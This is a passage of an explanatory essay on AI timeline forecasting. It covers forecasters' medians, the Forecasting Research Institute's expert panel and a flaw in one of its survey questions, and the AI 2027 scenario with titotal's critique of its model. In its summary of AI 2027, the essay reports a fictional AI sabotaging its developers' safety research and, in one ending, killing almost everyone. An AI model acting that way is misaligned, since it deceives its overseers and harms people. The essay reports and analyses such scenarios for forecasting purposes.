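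Counted from early 2026, those medians are about 4 and 19 years away. Erdil's is now about five times as far away as Kokotajlo's, down from ten times, though the milestones are not quite the same. Kokotajlo's median is still about 4 years away, and its date may have moved later simply because time passed without AGI, not because Erdil persuaded him. If his 2023 forecast was lognormal, with a log standard deviation between 1 and 1.5, the passing of time alone would have moved his median to between late 2029 and late 2031.

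Cotra's median had moved earlier by early 2025. She put her forecast close to that of a commenter whose view was the geometric mean of her 2023 median and Kokotajlo's, or about 7 years.

In a conversation that Epoch AI published in 2025, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett also disagreed about when the American economy would grow by more than 5% a year. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was 30 to 35 years or more. Erdil said this was almost exactly the 2023 dialogue again, with Barnett in Cotra's place and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in Kokotajlo's. Amodei's timeline was about a third as long as Barnett's.

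Barnett argued that AI had mastered games, language and mathematics one after another, so perhaps only one or two major abilities were left, such as carrying out plans in the real world. Erdil replied that those successes had taken a decade and about nine orders of magnitude of growth in computation, and that another three orders might be enough for one more ability, which might not be the one that mattered.

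They also interpreted the same failures differently. In one puzzle, a model could pay $1 per file to search ten files for a password worth $3. Searching until the password is found costs $5.50 on average, so the right choice is not to start, but the models searched anyway. Erdil took such mistakes as signs of a deep gap, while Barnett thought developers might fix them within a few years.

### One shape, stretched

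The philosopher Toby Ord used the three 2023 curves in his essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) to argue that people should stop choosing between short and long forecasts. He pointed out that the curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal.

Erdil's statements in the dialogue let us check this. He gave a 6% chance of AGI by 2027, a 67% chance that it would take less than 75 years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than 175. A lognormal curve with a median of 40 years and a log standard deviation of 1.5 gives 6%, 66% and 84%. The same curve, rescaled to Cotra's median, gives a 22% chance by 2027, close to her stated 20%. It fits her forecast less well at the late end, where it gives a 23% chance of a wait longer than 40 years instead of about 15%.

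If Kokotajlo's curve was as wide as the other two, it overlapped Cotra's by about 70% and Erdil's by 44%. Ana and Ben are surer of their dates, so their curves overlap by only 30%, even though the ratio between their medians is smaller. Ord's description is therefore about right. But someone planning for 2027 faced forecasts of 50% and 6%, and the curves' shared shape doesn't show that Erdil's dates were late because he doubted the route.

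Ord thinks much of the public argument comes from people quoting different parts of similar probability distributions. People who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, because even a modest chance of that matters a great deal. More cautious people say it will more likely take 10 or 20 years. Ord agrees with both statements, since his own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

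The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also shifted. In an essay that Ord cites, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner observed that "long" timelines have become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, and people with long ones did not foresee it within 30. Now many who defend long timelines say 10 or 20 years. Someone could have kept the same forecast and moved from the short camp to the long one.

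Ord concluded that people should hedge against early arrival without giving up projects that take years. For example, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a book that takes five years to write would keep about 80% of its expected value. He also suspected that people who already work on AI's risks may be concentrating too much on the next few years.

A commenter on the essay accepted the case for broad uncertainty but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines, because an early arrival would be more dangerous, fewer people would have worked on it, and it's easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. The commenter added that work done for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less often true.

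Suppose, to simplify, that work aimed at the next five years is useless afterwards, and that other work is useless before then. With Ord's 20%, the short-term work has to be four times as valuable when it applies to be worth choosing. With the commenter's 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, it only has to be slightly more valuable. If short-term work stays useful later, it needs even less of an advantage. Both would agree that their uncertainty is broad, so the argument is about how much more a person can achieve in the dangerous early case.

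### Soon, or perhaps never

Cotra has since taken part in a debate that looks more like a difference in direction. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, now at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could become self-sufficient. AI would be self-sufficient if, after every human died, AI systems and their robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories and keep increasing their numbers. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years, which is a shorter wait than she gave in 2023 for AI that could do remote jobs. Lee says it may never happen.

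Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving, with a median of 50 years. A lognormal curve fitted to the part of his forecast in which it does arrive has a median of roughly 43 years. The chance that it never arrives therefore accounts for only about 7 years of the gap, and most of the rest is a disagreement about speed.

Lee argues largely from Hofstadter's law, which says that things take longer than expected even when you allow for the law. Six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. Self-driving software handled 99% of situations a decade ago, and the last 1% took far longer than people expected. Lee also doubts that AI would have the unwritten knowledge that keeps a chip factory running. Cotra answers that companies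 will have every reason to train AI on that work, and that a capable system could learn the rest by trial and error.

Their disagreement about robots is harder to express as a number of years. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly lack good brains, so the number built each year is already a trend worth extending. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from adequate, especially their hands and durability, so a trend worth extending may not have begun. He suspects that matching a body that heals itself could require a different kind of technology, which might take decades to develop.

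The forecasters agree on most of what to watch, including the cost, reliability and number of humanoid robots. Cotra also wants someone to count the people needed to keep today's AI running, which she guesses is tens of millions, and to track how fast that number falls. If specialised machines took over 99% of the work in factories and mines while humanoid robots remained rare, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficient AI, but Lee would take it as a sign that people will keep doing the last 1%.

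## Experts, superforecasters and the public on one panel

Cotra and Lee could work out where they differed, but a conversation between two people can't show how common either view is. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has put the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public about once a month. It calls the project the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and plans to continue for at least three years. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to help create it.

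### Who answers

The institute looked for experts whom a government might consult about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

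Each survey has five or six questions, and panelists give written reasons for their forecasts. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. Although experts earn more, the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 for the median superforecaster. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, unlike most earlier surveys of AI researchers.

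The institute had about 4,000 experts on its lists, and 280 of them (7%) took part. The rest of the 339 presumably joined on a participant's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort where they will do the most good, made up 14% of the original list but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the list but only 8% of those who answered.

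When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, their main results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting corrects only for the characteristics they recorded. If some economists joined because they take AI more seriously than their colleagues do, weighting can't correct for that. The public sample has a similar problem. It matches the American population on age, income, education and party, but it consists largely of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

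Panelists also see background figures with each question, which can be wrong. The institute told them that AI assisted 2% of American work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A later version of the study behind the 2% figure implied about 4.1%. The forecast is nine times the original figure and about 4.4 times the later one. Nobody knows what the experts would have forecast if they had seen the higher figure.

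### When most of the panel will call it AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey of April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

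Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Asking the two questions separately avoids the confusion that Carla's forecast caused. It also means that the typical expert gives AGI an even chance by about 2057, not 2050. With 20% set aside, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

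The missing 20% includes people who think AGI is impossible, people who expect it after 2100, and people who expect it sooner but think the panel won't agree that it has arrived. The institute has promised only three years of surveys, so anyone forecasting a vote in 2050 has to guess who will be voting.

The quartiles of 2039 and 2065 describe the typical expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement between experts. They are 13 and 39 years from 2026, and the median is 24 years away. The typical expert's range is about as wide as the one the RAND pattern of 1964 would give for the same median, 16 to 40 years, but RAND's quartiles measured disagreement among the panel's members.

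These dates are much later than the Metaculus median for the first general AI, which was October 2032 that July, even though Metaculus requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The panel's definition probably accounts for some of the difference, since it excludes a system that fails in a single office occupation. In a footnote, the institute describes the milestone in a third way, as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

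In the same survey, panelists also made much nearer-term forecasts about METR's measure of task length, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. When the survey opened, the best AI could do 1.5-hour software tasks at that rate. Panelists forecast the task length for the end of 2026 and the year it would reach 8 hours. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their median answers, using the middle of each year named.

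| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of 8-hour tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time during 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time afterwards | 15 months | 34 months | 89 months |

The three groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 2026, but their forecasts of when little more than one further doubling would occur differed by nine years. All three apparently expected progress to slow down, the public most sharply. The calculation is rough because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. Many panelists may also not have compared their answers. Either way, the groups' disagreement about speed was mainly about whether a trend they all accepted for the rest of the year would last.

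On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the figure kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 8 hours in early 2027.

### Slow forecasts and fast results

Panelists had already underestimated the pace of AI progress at least once. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

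The forecast was badly wrong, but it doesn't follow that five years of progress happened in a few weeks. The set had only 15 problems, so each additional one solved raises the score by nearly seven points. A reader of the post pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and multiplying their predicted waits by one to three would have given fairly accurate forecasts. Todd might be expected to favor this conclusion, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also reports that his own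 forecasts were too slow.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AGI much later than experts did, and in the panel's first surveys they still expected slightly less progress. By spring 2026, they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and 8-hour tasks.

The institute questions the same people repeatedly, so it can check whether individuals have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a level, while 11% lowered it by more than a level.

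### Disagreement among the experts

The experts disagree more than their median forecasts suggest. In 2025 the institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. An expert at the upper quartile gave odds about ten times as high as one at the lower quartile.

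A probability for one fixed year can't show whether an expert who said 30% expects an AI solution in 2050, doubts that AI will ever produce one, or has a stricter idea of what counts as substantial help. The experts disagreed just as much about medicine. The top quarter expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

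Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, so profession doesn't explain the split. Interviews by Field and colleagues had suggested a divide between company researchers and academics, but the panel has too few people from the leading companies to test this well.

For the questions where panelists gave a range, Murphy and colleagues separated disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, using the variance formula applied above to Ana and Ben. Disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49%.

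By comparison, experts and the public differ little. Across the questions about AI's progress and effects, a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. If the two groups did not differ, the figure would be 50%.

### Whether it will be good

All the groups expect AI to become more capable, but they disagree about how soon. They also differ on whether it will be good for the United States. In the spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought its effect over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public.

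Part of that gap could still come from disagreement about speed, because someone who expects AI to do little has no reason to call its effect positive. But the typical expert and a large part of the public also expected opposite effects on people's ability to make difficult decisions. Among experts, 58.3% thought AI would improve it, compared with 36.9% of the public, and 39% of the public thought AI would make it worse. The two groups agreed about relationships, with about two thirds of each expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful ones.

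In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey that also asked Americans about AI's effect over the next 20 years. As Murphy and colleagues point out, Pew collected opinions rather than forecasts of measurable outcomes. The institute's question about positive effects has the same limitation, so nobody will be able to score the 57.5% or the 42%.

Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's overall effect, but they also gave the highest chance of a large AI-driven disaster. The public was less positive about AI and gave the lowest chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panelists' estimates, from the May and June survey, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

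In that survey, panelists also estimated the chance of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered once assuming "slow" progress up to 2030, in which AI is still a capable assistant, and once assuming "rapid" progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress.

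Suppose Ana gives rapid progress by 2030 a 50% chance, Ben gives it 5%, and both accept the experts' figures. If every other future counts as slow, Ana's probability of catastrophe is 6% and Ben's is 2.4%. With these figures, disagreement about speed alone could make two people's probabilities of catastrophe differ by at most a factor of five. In 2023, the sceptics' and concerned participants' probabilities of a similar kind of disaster differed by a factor of more than 100, so they must have disagreed about much more than speed.

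The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the June and July 2026 survey on AI's benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The median expert also expected tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress, down from about 2.5 million in 2023.

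Yet no group's median forecast put the world's average life satisfaction above 6.1 out of 10 in any scenario, compared with 5.44 in 2025. Some panelists noted that a financial crisis and a pandemic had barely moved the average. Others thought the wealth would not be widely shared. An expert could expect all the medical gains and still hesitate to call the overall effect positive.

### A vote reported as a probability

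The institute had introduced its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in the first survey, in 2025. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for AI's progress.

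The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the difference in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), using an election as a comparison. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

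In December 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out the consequences. A panelist's expected vote share depends on three beliefs. Let $p$ be the chance of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway. The expected share is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Ana and Ben can now give the same answer for different reasons. Ana thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, but expects most panelists to be reluctant to say it has happened. Ben thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, but expects a fifth of the panel to say it has happened even if it hasn't.

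| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 50% | 5% |
| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | 40% | 80% |
| Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 6% | 20% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Their beliefs about AI differ by a factor of ten, but the survey would record them as agreeing. A panelist's answer is sure to equal their probability of rapid progress only if they expect everyone to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise.

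The best answer also depends on the scoring. The institute penalises the square of the error, so panelists do best by giving the average share they expect. If it penalised the absolute error, they would do best by giving the median share, and Ben should say 20%. Probably few panelists worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted that he had misread it.

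The institute asked about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question about rapid progress with no answer to score. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that asking about the vote can be useful even when a panelist's own opinion is not, because someone who stubbornly calls any amount of progress rapid can still honestly forecast what the other experts will say.

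But this method works best when the outcome will be clear, which is when a vote is least necessary. Bouchard imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will say yes or nearly all will say no, so the average share a forecaster expects is almost exactly the probability of an eruption. The institute chose a vote for AI progress because the outcome would be disputed, but when experts dispute the outcome, the expected share can differ from the probability.

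By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger objected that the mistake didn't affect the paper's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this but replied that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and readers were especially likely to quote this one. The correction fixes the description but doesn't show what the experts believed, because some may have answered the question that the institute first said it had asked.

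titotal proposed asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the panel's most common choice, and then for the share that would agree with them if they were right. The first answer can't be scored, but the others can, and together they would tell Ana and Ben apart. The AGI question of 2026 is closer to this, because panelists gave the chance of a majority and not the size of a vote. It still doesn't include their own probability that AGI will exist.

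The institute's short summaries have drawn other complaints. Good Judgment, which supplied the superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post about when AI would beat them on a forecasting test had left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone could check the full report.

### How slow was "slow"?

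Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours, write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, and make a song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and put the chance of it by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. Someone who expected progress to stall had no lower option, and calling such an ambitious future "slow" might have led others to raise their forecasts.

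A co-author replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The co-author said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Other questions, such as the one using Silver's scale, let panelists say that AI would matter very little. The co-author agreed that the paper should have kept the words "best matching" when it reported the results.

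Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers were reassuring. If panelists had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, he thought, they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard answered that people could equally have taken a much higher figure as proof that the wording hadn't swayed panelists, so the result can't show whether the wording mattered. Bouchard seems right, since AI Impacts learned how much its wording mattered only by asking in more than one way.

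The objection now looks weaker for software than for robots. By May 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours about half the time in METR's tests, so the software part of the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious, although freelance jobs are messier than test tasks. But when Bouchard checked in December 2025, Metaculus users' median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, a year and a half after the scenario's deadline. A panelist who expected the software progress but doubted the robots would have had to decide which mattered more. The paper's author said the institute was testing how different wordings affected the panel and would publish the results.

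## AI 2027, its critics and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Unlike the nanofactory stories of 2007, it came with a forecasting model and code, which critics could check.

Until the end of 2026, AI in the story mostly gets better at coding and starts to speed up AI research. In early 2027 it almost fully automates coding, and China steals the leading American company's model. AI then improves itself so quickly that superintelligence follows within about a year. Staff at the company notice signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other the company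 slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

### A story set in a likely year

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Thomas Larsen joined in the middle of that year, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but delaying the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's own median was about 2031. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, attributes Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 to events after publication, which doesn't quite fit Lifland's account.

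Lifland and his co-authors were comfortable with 2027 because they all thought it was the most likely single year or close to it. They also knew that most of the story's details would be wrong. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI develops.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the story more realistic, because a typical future contains some events that nobody would have predicted individually. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include one.

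Read as a prediction, the story's date leaves out most of what Kokotajlo believes about timing. In early 2026, his most likely year for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by the peak of his distribution, so a story set at the peak would have about a 73% chance of being too early, even if his distribution were exactly right.

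The same forecast assigns a 28% probability to the American presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability in his forecast.

### From task length to a date

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The story's date didn't come from the model. Lifland says the authors built it fairly late and mainly used it to explain reasoning they already had.

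The simpler of AI 2027's two forecasting methods extrapolates METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI completes successfully 80% of the time. In spring 2025 this length was about 15 minutes, and the central estimate was that it would double in 4.5 months. As the task length required for a superhuman coder, Lifland chose 10 years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

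They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave 45% to a steady doubling time, 45% to one that keeps getting shorter, and 10% to one that gets longer. In the version that speeds up, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $T$ and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the previous one, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}.$$

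With $T$ at 4.5 months and 2,000 working hours in a year, the two thresholds give these waits, before any allowance for AI's help with research:

| Task length needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold for what AI must be able to do is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference puts their dates more than two years apart if the doublings come at a steady rate, but only about eight months apart if they speed up.

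The model then assumes that research speeds up as AI begins to help with it. In Lifland's version, AI made software research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. The original code moved between the two on a logarithmic scale, so research was already about three times its normal speed at the halfway point.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. One objection concerns the last row of the table, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that assumption, the task length becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach an infinite task length on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

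The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that nobody should change the starting length alone. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, then an AI limited to nanosecond tasks would also have a much longer doubling time, so the whole curve should move to the right. This is a fair defence of the curve, but it means the forecast depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. Shortening each doubling by 5% instead of 10% would double the time to infinity, and the original model treated the 10% as certain.

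titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards. For 2022 the formula gave a speed of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been holding researchers back. Jurkovic himself thought that they had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

The past data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. titotal fitted two of the curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fitted about equally well. However, one reached an infinite task length by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. Using six different interpretations of the same data, titotal got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 team agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

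The forecasters corrected everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, and made a few smaller fixes of their own. With these changes, the method's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The wait from publication roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55, although Lifland's estimates of the inputs had not changed.

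titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project replied that they have to assume something about AGI anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is paying a large cost now for a benefit spread over decades, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. This shows that people need a probability, but not that the model gives a better one than informed guesswork. It can do that only if its inputs are easier to judge than the date itself.

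The most important input, how much faster each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, is hard to judge. AI 2027 argues that the doublings must eventually speed up because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, describes a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. In AI 2027, the term means that the AI can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them.

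Even with the definition settled, the argument leaves open when the speeding up begins. Lifland tried to work out what he believed by comparing the difficulty of different jumps in task length, without looking at what his answers implied for the date. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 70%. On these estimates, most of the speeding up comes at task lengths that AI had not reached when he wrote. He told AXRP that his belief in the speeding up didn't depend much on past data, which makes it less sensitive to noise in the trend but also difficult to test early.

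### The rebuilt model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

Lifland had meanwhile become more confident that the doublings would speed up, which was the assumption titotal disliked most. He now puts the probability at 90%, with a wide range for the size of the speed-up. His date moved later despite this change, so the revision should not be read as a concession on that point.

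In both the old and new models, task length depends on effective computation, not directly on time. If spending on chips and the number of researchers grow more slowly before AGI arrives, each later doubling of task length may therefore take longer, even if it needs less computation.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to the complexity of the rebuilt model, which has 33 parameters compared with 8 in METR's alternative. If two forecasters disagreed about only one of the 33, the rate at which doublings get easier or harder, one could expect the automated coder in 2028 and the other in 2049. Counted from early 2026, those are waits of about 2 and 23 years, which differ by a larger factor than Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians did in their 2023 dialogue.

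The alternative model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33, avoids this sensitivity and still predicts the automation of nearly all AI research in about 2032. An early date is therefore less likely to depend entirely on the disputed curve, though the two models may share other assumptions.

In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier, after moving them later in 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder became mid-2028 and Lifland's became mid-2030, about two and four years away, even though they had written the scenario together. FutureSearch, which helped write the original timelines forecast, attributes the change to rapid progress at Anthropic. It adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. By that standard, revisions in both directions are less worrying than a steady drift in one.

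### Grading the world against the story

AI 2027 dates its events, so they can also be compared with what has happened. The AI Futures Project, which published the story, estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the story's pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the story. By August 2026 its estimate was between 70% and 90%.

This states a disagreement as a ratio of speeds, as with Ana and Ben. If both estimates count from April 2025, progress from January to August 2026 must have run at between 75% and 120% of the story's pace to bring the total up that far.

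Lifland evidently doesn't think the rest of the story can simply be stretched by the same factor. In the story, AI automates coding by about March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen in March 2028, and at 70–90%, between late spring 2027 and the beginning of 2028. Lifland's April median is more than two years later than any of these dates.

There are good reasons not to assume that progress will continue at 65% of the pace in AI 2027. If AI gets better at coding more slowly, it also starts helping with research later, and each delay adds to the next. A delay could also push the remaining progress into a period when spending on chips is growing much more slowly. Early progress at 65% of the scenario's pace could then mean a wait for superintelligence that is several times as long. But if researchers find a better method, progress could overtake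 the scenario after years of being behind it.

The estimates are even less informative about what happens after coding is automated. Until the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly continues existing trends, and someone who expected those trends to continue without a sudden acceleration would have predicted much the same. Its distinctive claim is that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, which no measurement of 2025 or early 2026 tests directly.

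One detailed scenario can't show which alternatives its authors considered. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because a single one would have made its authors look too confident, and they also held a contest for rival scenarios. In response, titotal wrote *Slopworld*, which describes a very different future, but said it was not a forecast.

### AI as a normal technology

Twelve days after AI 2027 appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate processes, and that a breakthrough in the first doesn't remove the limits on the others. They expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend more of their working time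 directing and checking it.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 partly about speed, since they expect changes that take two or three years in the scenario to take decades. They would still disagree with a version ten times slower, because they also dispute how AI gains power. In AI 2027, an AI that is intelligent enough gains power because governments and companies hand over more and more decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that capability turns into power so directly, because institutions can decide what an AI may control.

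Later in 2025, people from both sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

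Both sides also accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI will soon be capable enough to break the usual pattern, though it had looked like a disagreement about how society absorbs technology. Someone who thinks strong AGI is decades away can call AI normal for planning purposes without claiming that every possible AI would be.

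The authors could still disagree about how to recognise strong AGI, and about how much a very capable but imperfect AI could change the world before strong AGI arrives.

### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues divide disagreement about AGI into three cruxes: capability (whether present methods will reach AGI), diffusion (how fast AGI would spread through the economy), and takeoff (how fast AI would improve after reaching human level). All three involve disagreement about speed, and two involve other disagreements as well.

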